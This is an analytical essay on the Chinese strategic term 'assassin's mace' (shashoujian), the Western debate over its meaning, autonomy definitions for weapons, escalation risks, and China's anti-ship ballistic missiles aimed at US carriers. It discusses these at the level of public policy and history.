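# The "assassin's mace" in Chinese strategy and autonomous long-range strikes on carriers and command posts

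## Long-range strike, autonomy and escalation: the terms explained

"Assassin's mace" (*shashoujian*, 杀手锏) is a Chinese expression for a decisive means of winning. Since the 1990s, Chinese and American writers have applied it to weapons that might let China beat a stronger opponent, chiefly those for stopping American aircraft carriers and breaking the networks that direct American forces. They disagree about what the phrase means in military use. Such attacks are long-range strikes, launched from hundreds or thousands of miles away by people who never see the target. These strikes rely on distant sensors, communications, and increasingly on software that does work people used to do.

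Firing a missile from a truck in China at a carrier a thousand miles out in the Pacific involves several steps. A satellite's radar detects a large object, and a person or program has to identify it as a warship rather than a tanker. Another sensor then has to find the ship again, because at 30 knots it covers 15 nautical miles in half an hour. A staff picks a launcher and a commander gives the order. The ship keeps moving while the missile flies. Near the end of the flight, the missile's seeker (the sensor that finds and follows the target) switches on and detects several ships. Something has to determine which one the missile attacks, and afterwards somebody has to find out whether it hit anything.

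### The kill chain and the kill web

Officers call this sequence the kill chain. The Department of Defense (2018) calls it "dynamic targeting" in its joint doctrine. The six steps below roughly follow the explanation for outsiders in Sandboxx's *What is a kill chain and why it matters for modern militaries*, with the carrier as the target.

1. Find: analysts use whatever intelligence they have to identify the intended target. A radar return becomes "probably a carrier".
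2. Fix: they work out its coordinates.
3. Track: they follow its movement, so that the coordinates stay true.
4. Target: a staff chooses the weapon and the launcher, and a commander decides whether to fire.
5. Engage: the crew fires, and the missile finds its way to the ship.
6. Assess: somebody checks the result and decides whether to fire again.

The Lightning Press' *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)* points out that the same steps apply to non-lethal means, so an operator has to find a headquarters and fix its location before jamming its radios, just as they would before destroying it.

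The chain is fragile because all six steps must work. If each step works nine times in ten and failures are independent, the whole chain works with probability 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. The defender needs to break only one link, by hiding the ship, blinding the satellite, jamming the radio, or confusing the seeker.

A kill web is a network in which any sensor can supply any weapon, so that losing one link does not break the chain. If the satellite goes blind, a drone or a submarine supplies the position instead, and if the first launcher is out of reach another one takes the shot. Give every step in the example a second, independent way of getting done and each step fails only one time in a hundred. The whole then succeeds with probability 0.99⁶, about 0.94. (Real networks will do worse than that. Two sensors that report through the same relay satellite are not independent.)

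When the target is moving, the kill web also matters after launch. Trevithick (2026) writes in *China's Surging AI-Fueled 'Kill Web' Battle Networks* that some very long-range strikes would be difficult or impossible without regular position updates to the weapon in flight. So many connected systems can produce more data than people can read. Trevithick sees the main use of AI as handling that data: sifting sensor feeds, flagging possible items of interest, helping to identify them, perhaps proposing which weapon to use, and getting the information to whoever needs it. None of these tasks involves AI firing a weapon, but several influence what the person who fires it believes.

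### Why carriers and command nodes are worth the trouble

A high-value target is one whose loss would change the course of a campaign. An aircraft carrier qualifies because it is a mobile airfield, whose aircraft can attack targets in the air, at sea and on land without a base in any nearby country. The U.S. Navy's *Aircraft Carriers* (2025) describes "Where are the carriers?" as the first question leaders ask in a crisis. A carrier travels in a strike group. Popular Science's *What are carrier strike groups, the ships the US sent near Israel?* gives the usual escort as three or four surface warships and an attack submarine, which is assumed to be present although the Navy does not announce it.

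A 2025 U.S. Navy briefing lists about 5,000 people aboard one carrier: 2,800 to run the ship, 2,000 in the air wing and 200 staff. The carrier also holds more than 65 aircraft. *Everyone Fights* (Rodriguez, 2024) puts the USS *Gerald R. Ford*'s whole group at roughly 5,500 sailors and five ships. Most of the people in a group may therefore be on one ship, and crippling it would have enormous political consequences as well as being militarily useful. The Navy also cannot replace a carrier within the span of a war. The *Enterprise* left service in 2012, and its replacement, the *Ford*, did not arrive until 2017.

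Command nodes are the headquarters, communications hubs and sensor centres through which commanders direct their forces. A headquarters combines reports from many sensors into one shared picture of who is where, assigns tasks, and keeps friendly units from shooting at each other or colliding. Much of this now runs on software. *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes Ukraine's Delta system, which combines feeds from drones, commercial satellites and acoustic detectors with reports that civilians send in through chatbots. If such a node is destroyed, the launchers, ships and aircraft that depended on it may be intact, but their crews no longer know where to aim or which of them is supposed to fire.

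### Autonomy, one function at a time

"Is this missile autonomous?" is a poor question until one says what job the machine is doing. Four jobs matter here.

Navigation means getting to the right area, which modern missiles have done without human help for decades. Target recognition means identifying what the sensor has detected, such as a carrier, a tanker or a decoy. Target selection means choosing which recognised object to attack. The decision to attack is the choice of whether to use force against that object now. A program can do the first three and leave the fourth to a person, for instance by ranking the ships it has detected and showing the top one to an operator, who decides whether to press the button to attack.

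The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human input. The definition does not depend on how sophisticated the weapon is. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026), the Israeli Harpy drone, which could detect and attack enemy radars by itself in the early 1990s, arguably meets it. A far more sophisticated missile does not meet it if the missile can attack only a ship that a person has chosen.

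Experts who share this vocabulary can still disagree about a given weapon. Just Security writes that the V2U, a Russian attack drone, can reportedly find, select and strike targets without an operator. CSIS, writing in the same month, calls the V2U fully autonomous but also says that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy. The difference is mostly one of definition. CSIS uses "end-to-end autonomy" for a machine that receives a goal and works out the rest, including its route, which goes well beyond selecting and attacking targets.

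There is no internationally agreed definition of autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes, and China's differs sharply from the American one. Kania (2020), in *“AI Weapons” in Chinese Military Innovation*, recounts that in 2018 Chinese diplomats at the United Nations favoured banning the use of "fully autonomous lethal weapons systems", which they described as weapons that, among other things, strike indiscriminately and cannot be switched off once started. Hardly any military wants such weapons, and China could sign a ban on them and still build nearly everything that the Pentagon would call autonomous.

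### Where the person stands

The usual shorthand places a human in, on or out of "the loop".

With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only what a person has approved. The Pentagon calls this semi-autonomous. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Navies want this arrangement to defend against saturation attacks, which use more weapons at once than the defence can engage, because no crew could approve each shot in time. With a human out of the loop, the person's only role is to choose, before launch, when to fire, into what area, and against what sort of target.

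A person can stop a weapon only if there is enough time and a working communications link. A sailor standing beside a ship's own defensive gun has a link that an enemy will find hard to cut. An officer supervising a missile a thousand miles away may lose the link to jamming at the critical moment, and a human on the loop then becomes a human out of the loop without anyone having decided it. The 2023 directive tries to address this by requiring weapons to finish their engagements within the time and area that commanders intended, and otherwise to break off or request further input, but a request also depends on the link.

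The same hardware can also fall into different categories depending on the orders its users receive. Anduril, an American arms maker, sells a drone called the Altius that can carry out a whole mission by itself. The company has advertised it with an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview, cited by Just Security, that the operator still makes the final decision on each target. This makes Chinese weapons harder to judge from outside. Kania warns that nobody can tell a system's level of autonomy from its appearance, which is most of what a parade or sales brochure shows.

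### Homing on a target and choosing one

An ordinary guided missile may receive no human input after launch and still not be an autonomous weapon. Whether it is one depends on what a human decided before launch.

A missile is homing if an officer designates a particular ship and the missile's seeker steers towards it. It is choosing its target if the officer designates only a stretch of sea and a description, such as "any carrier in this box". The missile's movements in the final seconds could be identical in both cases. The glossary of the Department of Defense directive draws the boundary at the "specific target group". A particular flotilla of enemy vessels counts as selected by an operator, but a general class, such as a model of tank, does not. The directive treats "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous provided that the operators' procedures "maximize the probability" that only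 the selected targets are in the seeker's view when it activates.

Much depends on that condition, and the directive attaches no number to it. It is easy to meet for a ship sighted two minutes ago in empty ocean. It may not be easy for a ship last seen an hour ago near a shipping lane, because the area of uncertainty (where the ship may be, given its last known position and the time since) has grown to include other people's ships. The officer still believes the order was "hit that carrier", but the seeker and its software are now selecting a target from several ships.

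Just Security describes a similar problem on land. A drone swarm sets out to attack a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before it arrives. The directive does not settle whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks that probably belonged to the group. Chinese designers seem to want the full range of control options in one weapon. Kania quotes a senior missile designer at a Chinese state arms company who expected commanders to be able to steer future cruise missiles in real time, fire and forget them, or give them extra tasks in mid-flight.

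### Three ways a war can grow

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as crossing a line. The RAND Corporation's 2008 study *Dangerous Thresholds* stresses that such lines exist in people's minds, and that one side may not know where the other has drawn them. The study distinguishes three mechanisms of escalation.

In deliberate escalation, a government knowingly crosses a line and expects to gain by it. Germany did this in the First World War when it began unrestricted submarine warfare, hoping to strangle the British war economy.

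Inadvertent escalation occurs when one side acts deliberately but does not expect its opponent to see the act as crossing a line. In late 1950, American-led United Nations forces drove north through Korea. They had considered and dismissed the possibility that China would intervene, but it did. For decades, historians thought the trigger was the approach to the Yalu River, on the Chinese border, but later work with Chinese records points to the crossing of the 38th parallel, much further south. Entanglement, where nuclear and conventional forces share bases, sensors or communications, can lead to the same kind of error today. *Preventing the Unthinkable* (2022), from HCSS, a research centre in The Hague, includes an attack on such shared command systems among its scenarios for unintentional escalation between Russia and the West.

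Accidental escalation starts from an act nobody intended. On 24 August 1940 a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force bombed Berlin the following night, and that raid contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz.

Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation need different remedies, which can work against each other. Threats may deter deliberate escalation. They do not prevent inadvertent escalation, where the other side first has to learn that a line exists, or accidents caused by a faulty seeker, which call for better engineering, training and rules for opening fire. Keeping forces ready to fire at short notice to deter an attack can make accidents more likely. A single event can also fit more than one category. If an officer launches a missile on purpose and it selects the wrong ship, the launch is deliberate but the choice of target is accidental,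 and the navy that lost the ship sees only that somebody attacked it.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) is sceptical about unintended escalation, arguing that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few conflicts have broken out without policymakers' authorization. That seems right about how wars begin, but it is less reassuring about how they spread, since the fighting in Korea in 1950 and over England in 1940 was already under way when it escalated.

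## China's call for "assassin's mace" weapons and the dispute over the term

*Shashoujian* combines the characters *sha* (kill), *shou* (hand) and *jian* (here a short club, usually translated "mace"). How sinister the term sounds in English depends on how the translator groups them. *Shashou* means "hitman", so grouping the first two characters gives "assassin's mace". Grouping the last two gives *shoujian*, or "hand mace", which makes the full term "killing mace".

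*Demystifying Shashoujian* (Bruzdzinski, 2004) describes the club as 15 to 20 inches long, a few pounds in weight and able to fit inside a wide sleeve. A forged one could break a sword or crush a skull through a helmet. Using it well took long practice and some deception, and the opponent got little or no warning.

A legend set in the Tang dynasty (618–907) supplies the rest of the meaning. A general famous for his skill with the club taught it to his cousin but held back the strongest move, because a cousin who knew everything might become the better fighter. The move he kept to himself was the *shashoujian*. In the story, then, the word names a technique and not a weapon. (Bruzdzinski, an American defence analyst, took the legend from a Taiwanese cultural website and calls the phrase's real origin elusive.)

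Chinese speakers now also use the phrase outside military contexts. It can mean a player who scores decisive goals, whatever puts a firm ahead of its rivals, or, in love, a winning smile. Soyoung Ho, whose 2006 Washington Monthly article "Panda Slugger" attacked the military reading of the term, found it in pieces on subjects ranging from soccer to romance.

American officials mostly encountered the phrase through the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, which translated foreign media for the US government. From 1996 its translators rendered the phrase in at least 15 ways. Some were alarming ("killer weapons", "sure-to-win striking power"), some were bland ("new type weapons"), and one was "vital acupuncture point weapons". People who read only the English could not see that the same three characters kept recurring, and Bruzdzinski thinks this is one reason American analysts noticed them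 so late. To fix this, Bruzdzinski left the term untranslated everywhere, which makes the pattern visible but also makes an ordinary expression, much like "silver bullet" in English, look like a code name.

### The Gulf War and the calls for new weapons

In 1991 an American-led coalition routed an Iraqi army whose equipment was largely Russian and Chinese, according to a 2001 hearing of the U.S.-China Commission, which advises Congress. In June 1991 the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, had its Academy of Military Science hold a forum on the war. Chinese military thinkers split into three schools. One held to Mao's "People's War", one wanted to prepare for limited high-technology wars, and one argued that precision weapons and information networks had changed war so much that China should leap ahead instead of catching up step by step.

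Early advocates of *shashoujian* weapons came from the last of these schools. The phrase appeared in the academy's journal, *China Military Science*, in 1995. Michael Pillsbury, a Pentagon adviser who reads Chinese, identifies General Wang Pufeng as the first senior officer to propose using such weapons to defeat the American military.

Writers soon linked the phrase to a much older idea, "the inferior defeats the superior". Deng Xiaoping had warned that even after 10 or 20 years of modernisation China would still be the weak side trying to beat the strong one. In March 1997 General Liu Jingsong, then head of the academy, connected this idea to *shashoujian* weapons. He also discussed in a restricted journal how to use them to attack an American aircraft carrier. Colonel Yu Guohua of the PLA's National Defence University argued that even a weak army has a few strengths, which it should use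 against a strong enemy's weaknesses.

Yu admitted that no weaker side had yet won a high-tech war, but offered only the weak explanation that such wars had a short history and had all been unusual. Another PLA writer was encouraged by the Yugoslav army's performance under NATO bombing in 1999. Bruzdzinski reasonably calls this a leap, since hiding equipment from bombers is not the same as defeating them.

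China's leaders were using the term "assassin's mace" by the late 1990s. Bruzdzinski collected their statements, and the endnotes show where they appeared.

| Date | Speaker | What the speaker wanted | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1997 | Liu Shunyao, air force commander | "a certain scale of shashoujian", as soon as possible | *Liaowang*, a state news magazine |
| August 1998 | Chi Haotian, defence minister | "create some shashoujian", as part of Jiang Zemin's plan for the military | A Hong Kong magazine |
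| February 1999 | General Fu Quanyou, one of the PLA's top commanders | "high-quality shashoujian weapons" for beating a better-equipped enemy | *China Military Science* |
| May 1999 | Jiang Zemin, president and head of the Central Military Commission | A new *shashoujian*, quickly, after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | A Hong Kong magazine, in March 2001 |
| August 1999 | Jiang Zemin | "several new shashoujian", quickly | *PLA Daily*, in February 2001 |
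| March 2000 | Fu Quanyou | To "lose no time" in developing them | *PLA Daily* |
| August 2000 | Jiang Zemin, in a secret memo | *Shashoujian* weapons in place of large budget increases | A Hong Kong newspaper |

Fu's two statements and Jiang's August 1999 statement are reliably sourced, because they appeared in the PLA's own publications. The sourcing for the others varies. Chi's words may well be accurate, but they reached American readers through a Hong Kong magazine.

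Some of the apparent repetition also comes from how Bruzdzinski counted. The chapter quotes Jiang's August 1999 call and, as a separate item, a statement that a Party researcher named Wang Congbiao attributed to Jiang in February 2001. Both quotations come from the same article by Wang in *PLA Daily* and are almost certainly two translations of one sentence. They match clause for clause, except that one translator wrote "several new shashoujian" and the other "the new shashoujian" (Chinese nouns usually have no plural form, so the translator has to guess). The call from May 1999 is worded nearly the same way, and the magazine that carried it came out about two weeks after Wang's article. Jiang may have said much the same thing in May and in August, or the magazine may have misdated the August remark. A misdating would weaken the case that the embassy bombing prompted the demand.

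The August 2000 memo has the most interesting content but one of the weaker sources. According to the *Hong Kong iMail*, Jiang refused the PLA's requests for large budget increases and instead ordered the development of *shashoujian*, because resources were limited and should go first to areas of vital strategic importance. In November, Jiang was reported in another newspaper article to have called for such weapons so that China would hold the initiative over Taiwan, whether it settled the matter peacefully or not. Bruzdzinski says the second leak validated the first, but two press leaks about the same leader do not independently confirm each other. The reasoning attributed to Jiang is still believable, since a government that cannot afford to match the American navy ship for ship has good reason to look for a cheaper way to keep it away.

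### The reported "998" project

In June 2000 a Hong Kong newspaper, *Tai Yang Pao*, published what it called the secrets of Beijing's "998 State Security Project". The leadership had supposedly approved the project in August 1999 at its summer retreat in Beidaihe, with Jiang leading the group in charge. The plan was to speed up new weapons to resist American "hegemonism". It reportedly included ship-launched and cruise missiles, the early fielding of laser weapons, an end to talks with Washington on weapons proliferation, and a revision of China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

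Pillsbury believed that an official source, Wang's article in *PLA Daily*, had confirmed the plan to develop *shashoujian* weapons. The passage Bruzdzinski quotes from the article is the same sentence by Jiang, in which Jiang calls for new *shashoujian* but mentions no project. Read literally, Bruzdzinski's endnotes also credit the details of 998 to Wang, through a string of "ibid." entries. This is probably a mistake, since China would be unlikely to announce a retreat from its no-first-use pledge in the army's newspaper.

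The *Tai Yang Pao* story appeared under the name Wen Jen. Under that name, the newspaper also reported a "126" weapons programme in March 2000 and a "122" project that December. Bruzdzinski notes that the word *shashoujian* is not used for either. Three secret national weapons programmes is an unusual number for one reporter to write about in a year. Wen Jen may have had an excellent source, but outsiders can't check this from the published record.

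Better evidence comes from the newspaper of China's missile force, which reported in mid-2002 that the Central Military Commission and the PLA's four general departments had approved "several projects for shashoujian weapons". It said that some of these weapons were already in service and others had final designs, and that staff at one research institute spent nearly 200 days a year on the work and had written more than 10,000 technical reports. So by 2002 officials were applying the label to real, approved projects. The projects' existence was apparently not much of a secret, since an official newspaper wrote about them openly.

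Bruzdzinski acknowledges that the PLA's references to such weapons do not prove that a secret programme exists, and that nobody can prove that it does not. The inability to disprove the programme is not evidence for it, because the same is true of any supposed secret programme.

### Yang Zhibo's definition

The closest thing to a formal Chinese definition comes from Senior Colonel Yang Zhibo, a researcher at the air force's command college, writing in the air force newspaper in May 2002. Yang defined a *shashoujian* as "whatever the PLA needs to win" in future local, high-technology wars. It includes both hardware, meaning weapons and equipment, and software, meaning combat methods, such as ways of attacking stealth aircraft, early-warning aircraft and cruise missiles.

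Yang described the *shashoujian* as a combined land, sea and air system for all the services, and insisted that one or two advanced weapons do not qualify. Building it takes a long programme that develops weapons, methods and training together. In Yang's view, China may use foreign technology but should not buy the complete system abroad, because the enemy would already know how it works, other countries may refuse to sell their secret technology, and a war could cut off the supply.

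Those who believe the term refers to a weapons programme can point to the words "development program", but sceptics can reply that a category defined as whatever is needed to win could include any weapon. The title of Yang's article, "An Attempt at Analysis", favours the sceptics a little, because an officer who had an official definition would not have needed to attempt one. Yang also used a variant spelling, *sashoujian*, in which *sa* suggests a sudden thrust of the mace, and a fixed technical term would be less likely to have two versions.

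Whatever its official standing, the definition fits poorly with the popular image of a single wonder weapon, because Yang described something closer to a kill web than to any one missile.

### A weapons category or a figure of speech?

Pillsbury did more than anyone to bring the phrase to Washington, and argued that it meant a class of weapons that a weaker China could use to defeat a stronger United States by striking its vulnerabilities. The evidence came mostly from Chinese writings. Pillsbury found more than 20 Chinese articles that used the term, and found that the people using it were more senior by 2000 than in the mid-1990s. Another researcher, Thomas Torda, had compiled a list of 14 systems that Chinese writers called *shashoujian*, including supersonic anti-ship cruise missiles and electromagnetic pulse weapons. Pillsbury also told Bruzdzinski that a senior PLA strategist, when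 asked about the term, had said it could not be discussed.

That last item carries little weight. Generals were using the word in newspapers, so what the strategist could not discuss was presumably the weapons.

The rest relies on a theory of how to read Chinese sources, which Pillsbury set out in another report, the U.S.-China Commission's *China's Perceptions of the USA*, written in late 2001. It holds that Party members have access to confidential Party documents and must keep their public debates within Party guidance, so when dozens of them use the same stock phrase, they are probably quoting a central document. The method is sensible, but it works best on phrases that nobody would use otherwise, since dozens of writers may use an ordinary idiom without quoting any document.

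In August 2002, the Harvard political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston counted uses of the term *shashoujian* ("assassin's mace"). According to Mark Gabrielson's *Shashoujian* (China-US Focus, 2013), Johnston found hardly any in Chinese military and political rhetoric before 1999, although writers on economics had already used the term widely and it was common in popular culture. Johnston saw nothing exotic in it and suggested "silver bullet" as a natural translation.

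The count shows that the military borrowed a phrase already in general use, but it does not fully explain how the phrase then spread. *Shashoujian* was nearly absent from official language until 1999, and it caught on in the same year that the country's leader asked for several new ones. That looks a lot like subordinates repeating their leader's language. Johnston can therefore be right that the term is an idiom while Pillsbury is right that its spread reflected guidance from the top, but neither finding establishes that there was a secret project.

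Johnston and Pillsbury both noticed that Chinese writers say other countries have *shashoujian* too. In 1998 an author in *PLA Daily* counted at least five American ones, including the F-117A stealth aircraft, the B-2A bomber and the Tomahawk cruise missile. This usage fits poorly with definitions of the term as a weapon of the weak, because the United States was then the world's strongest military power.

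Ho's attack in the Washington Monthly was the rudest. Ho asked readers to imagine a Chinese researcher who hears an American official call for "kick-ass weapons" and concludes that there must be a secret "kick-ass weapons" programme. Ho also checked some of Pillsbury's translations. Pillsbury had quoted three sentences by a Chinese general with "we" as the subject ("We can make the enemy's command centers not work..."), but two Chinese speakers who translated the original for Ho found no "we" in it, and the general had named no countries. Pillsbury had also cited a naval essay as showing how China could defeat a larger navy, though the essay never mentioned China.

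Pillsbury answered that Chinese authors avoid naming the United States directly, and that the general had explained in person how to interpret the passage. Pillsbury's *China hawk talk*, a letter of reply to the magazine, adds that his work had always been about how Chinese authors debate strategic concepts, not what China will do. The first answer may be true, but an interpretation should not appear inside quotation marks, so Pillsbury's paraphrases warrant caution.

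Ho's criticisms do much less to undermine the record of what Chinese leaders asked for. Fu's statements do not depend on Pillsbury's translations, and Bruzdzinski quotes them from the government's translation service. The "kick-ass" comparison also omits the official demand for the weapons. If the American president and the country's top general had both demanded kick-ass weapons in speeches about military planning, and an official newspaper had then reported that several such projects had won approval, the Chinese researcher would have good reason to look for the weapons, even if it was a mistake to think "kick-ass" was a technical term.

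Gabrielson traces the American use of "assassin's mace". The term appeared in policy writing in 1999, in congressional testimony in 2002, and in every annual Pentagon report on China's military from fiscal year 2003 to 2009, but not in the 2010 edition. Gabrielson concludes that American analysts had "captured ephemera". The history is useful, and it suggests that the term was a convenient label for people who already considered China a threat. But the term's disappearance from Pentagon reports is not evidence that it fell out of use in China, and Chinese leaders continued to use it.

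The sceptics mostly seem to be right about the language, but the threat to carriers is the same if "assassin's mace" is translated as "trump card". Chinese leaders asked for weapons that would give a poorer force a decisive advantage over a richer one, and PLA authors wrote repeatedly about using them against carriers. One article from 2002 listed aircraft, submarines, anti-ship missiles, torpedoes and mines as the carrier's five great killers. China then built up its submarines, its stock of mines and its anti-ship missiles, including ballistic ones.

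### Doshi's argument about strategy

Whatever the term means, Doshi (2021) offers an explanation of what the purchases were for. *The long game* argues that China has pursued three successive strategies to displace the United States from its leading position, first in Asia and then in the world. The first was to "blunt" American power. The Council on Foreign Relations' *A Review of Rush Doshi's "The Long Game"* summarises the cause as a "traumatic trifecta". The Tiananmen Square crisis in 1989 reminded Beijing that American ideas threatened the Party's rule, the Gulf War reminded it of the threat from American weapons, and the Soviet collapse removed the rival that had made China and the United States useful to each other.

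Doshi treats *shashoujian* as the military part of blunting. As Mastro (2022) explains in another review, he found concern in authoritative Chinese texts that China's forces looked strikingly like those of defeated Iraq, along with calls to invest in *shashoujian* capabilities. These were mainly for keeping an enemy out of the region ("anti-access/area denial" in Pentagon language) rather than projecting Chinese power far from home. Doshi's argument holds even without a secret project or a fixed technical meaning for the term, as long as the texts and the purchases reflect the same strategy.

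In 2006 Ho gave China's lack of aircraft carriers as a reason not to worry. China owned two old Soviet carriers, but they served as theme parks, and some experts thought it might have one ready for combat by 2015. Doshi's theory treats the lack of carriers as a possible sign of China's strategy, since a country whose first aim was to keep American carriers away would spend its money on submarines, mines and missiles and leave its own carriers for later.

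Poverty also explains this choice. Jiang's reported memo was about limited resources, and Deng expected China to remain the weaker side for decades. A government that wanted only to deter American intervention over Taiwan, not to displace anybody, would probably have bought much the same things. China has since built carriers too, which is consistent with Doshi's later stages but also with the country simply becoming richer. The purchases are therefore good evidence that China set out to counter American forces near its coast, but much weaker evidence of how far its ambitions went beyond that. Doshi has to rely on the texts to show those wider ambitions.

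### Xi Jinping's trump cards

In *Major Issues Concerning China’s Strategies for Mid-to-Long-Term Economic and Social Development*, an April 2020 speech on the economy after the first wave of Covid-19, Xi (2020) used the term for industrial technologies rather than weapons, telling officials to "forge some 'assassin's mace' technologies". He named high-speed rail, electric power equipment, new energy and communications equipment as industries where China should extend its lead. He argued that making foreign supply chains more dependent on China would give it a means of retaliation and deterrence. The Georgetown University editors who published the English translation read the purpose as discouraging other countries from starting trade wars. They also note that China did not publicise the speech until months after Xi gave it.

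English versions of this passage differ. The translation quoted above, which CSIS and Georgetown both host, keeps "assassin's mace". A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee referred to "killer technologies" (openparliament.ca). A second English version of Xi's speech has only "technologies that will give us a decisive advantage".

The two versions differ in meaning as well as tone. In the CSIS version, China's power to deter is "based on artificially cutting off supply to foreigners", which makes China the one cutting supplies and Xi sound too aggressive. In the other version, China deters foreigners from cutting off its supplies, and the Chinese sentence supports that reading. But this version makes Xi sound too mild on another point. He spoke of tightening the dependence of international production chains on China, which it renders as China deepening its "involvement" in them.

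*The Economist* concluded in *America and China are talking. But much gets lost in translation* (January 2025) that "assassin's mace" sounds sinister but means nothing more menacing than "trump card" or "ace up one's sleeve". Its podcast on the same theme, *Lost in translation*, applies the phrase to the world's dependence on advanced Chinese technology. The article's translation is surely right, but "nothing more menacing" is a little too comforting, since people play trump cards against opponents, and Xi's next point was about retaliation and deterrence.

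### What the term implies and what Western writers added

In Chinese, "assassin's mace" consistently refers to something with a decisive effect. The general's secret move, the footballer who scores, Fu's weapons for beating a better-equipped enemy and Xi's high-speed trains all give the side that has them an advantage that settles the contest. The other properties that military writers attach to the term are a genuine part of its usage, but it doesn't require them.

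Surprise is the most common of these. One Chinese author wanted such weapons used when the opponent "is not psychologically or materially prepared at all". Surprise is hard to reconcile with deterrence, which PLA writers also want from *shashoujian*, because a weapon cannot deter an enemy who doesn't know about it. Bruzdzinski answers that the PLA would reveal some weapons and hide others. Some *shashoujian* do not depend on surprise. A Chinese author applied the term to the navy's nuclear missile submarine and described it as striking back after an enemy attack.

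The idea that an assassin's mace should be hard to counter comes partly from secrecy and partly from Yang's advice against buying systems the enemy already understands. The idea that it should hit a weak point comes from wider PLA thinking about war. A 1996 essay in *China Military Science* urged commanders to find and hit the weak links in an enemy's operational system and bypass the strong ones, and PLA authors often named command centres, early-warning systems, reconnaissance satellites and supply lines as targets. They might have recommended all this without the word *shashoujian*. Xi's trains and power equipment have nothing to do with surprise or weak points.

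The "assassin" in "assassin's mace" is largely a product of translation, as is some of the term's drama. Bruzdzinski describes the perfect *shashoujian* strike as one that kills at once, without the victim ever seeing it coming, which fits the image of a club hidden in a sleeve. But the Chinese analyst quoted in support was discussing "decapitation" strikes on Taiwan's leaders, and the word *shashoujian* does not appear in the quotation. American writers also added the idea of a single secret national programme, based on the Hong Kong reports, and the idea that only the weaker side can have such a weapon. Even among those who take the term most seriously, there is little support for the idea that such a weapon could win a war by itself. Bruzdzinski rejects it, and a PLA author warned that these weapons work only in sensible combination with others.

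The officers and officials whom Bruzdzinski quotes wanted missiles, mines, submarines, jamming and attacks on computer networks. None of them asked for an autonomous weapon that picks its own target. China's interest in using AI for these jobs came later.

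## The anti-ship ballistic missile and the problem of hitting a moving carrier

A ballistic missile burns its fuel in the first few minutes and then coasts towards a point that its crew chose before launch, which suits it to attacking fixed targets such as runways and cities. An anti-ship ballistic missile carries a warhead that can steer towards a moving ship late in the flight, so a crew can attack a carrier from a truck parked far inland. China deployed the world's first, the DF-21D, according to *Chinese Anti-Ship Ballistic Missile (ASBM) Development* (Erickson, 2013).

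### Why China wanted it

The idea of using land-based missiles against ships is older than the technology to do it. In 1972 Vice Premier Zhang Chunqiao told the Central Military Commission that China did not need a big navy because missiles on shore could "hit any target". In *Using the Land to Control the Sea?*, Erickson and Yang (2009) trace the idea from that speech to the Pershing II, an American missile of the 1980s whose warhead could steer as it came down. Chinese specialists published more than fifty commentaries on the Pershing II.

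The Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96 made the carrier problem urgent for China. China held exercises and fired missiles near Taiwan, the United States sent two carrier groups, and China had no way to counter them. Larry Wortzel, then the American army attaché in Beijing, later testified that a senior Chinese officer told him China would sink the carriers with ballistic missiles. Wortzel did not know whether research had already begun, so his account is weak evidence of when the programme started. Chandrashekar (2011) puts the first feasibility studies in the late 1990s.

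A ballistic missile appealed to the PLA because it bypasses the carrier's best defence, its own aircraft. The U.S. Navy has relied on these aircraft since the 1920s to stop attackers before they get close, but they can do very little about a warhead falling from space. Erickson notes that previously only submarines offered a way around the air wing, and the Americans were good at hunting them.

The missile also looked cheap. Two Chinese observers put the cost of one missile and its launcher at $5 million to $10.5 million, while the carrier *Gerald R. Ford* cost about $13 billion. That comparison leaves out the cost of the satellites and radars that find the ship, without which the missile is useless. China was also free to build such missiles because it had never signed the 1987 treaty that barred Washington and Moscow from having land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km until the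 treaty ended in 2019.

### The 2004 textbook on attacking carriers

*The Science of Second Artillery Campaigns* is the fullest public account of how China might use these missiles. The PLA's press published the 406-page handbook in 2004 for commanders of the missile force, now called the Rocket Force. Erickson and Yang treat it as the PLA's institutional position because the General Staff contributed a foreword.

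It calls for "conventional missile strike groups" to serve as an assassin's mace. Here the phrase refers to units and the way commanders use them, which is closer to Yang Zhibo's definition than to the popular picture of a single carrier-killing missile.

A two-page passage gives five ways to use missiles against a carrier group. Commanders can harass the group with strikes. They can fire a salvo into the sea ahead of it as a warning. They can aim salvos towards one side of it while Chinese warships move to intercept, to push it away from a vulnerable area. If the carrier's aircraft are bombing the Chinese coast, they can hit the carrier "as with a 'heavy hammer'", scattering small bomblets over a wide area to wreck its aircraft, control tower and other exposed parts. They can also attack the group's electronics with warheads that home on radars or give off an electromagnetic pulse.

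The bomblets are meant to put the carrier out of action without having to sink it. Some Chinese planners apparently hope this would also carry less risk of escalation. That seems optimistic, since the flight deck may be crowded with people, fuel and bombs.

The warning shots are more worrying. A captain who sees a ballistic missile coming cannot tell that the launch crew intended it to miss, and Erickson and Yang point out that inadvertent escalation could follow because the Americans could easily mistake a warning for a failed attack. The textbook is concerned with accidental escalation. It calls for "very precise missiles" because one that strayed and hit a carrier could change "the nature of deterrence" and give the enemy an excuse to use force.

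The book is good evidence of what the PLA wanted, but not of what it had. It was finished in 2003, years before the DF-21D entered service, and Chinese doctrine often discusses theoretical capabilities as if they already existed.

### From the DF-21D to the DF-27

Erickson judged that by 2013 China had deployed the DF-21D in small numbers and could at least attempt to use it. China followed it with the larger DF-26, which Chinese state media call the "Guam killer". The Washington Times (2026) reports testimony by the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency that China added 50 DF-26s in 2025, for a total of 550. Only some would be for use against ships, because the DF-26 also attacks land targets and can carry a nuclear warhead.

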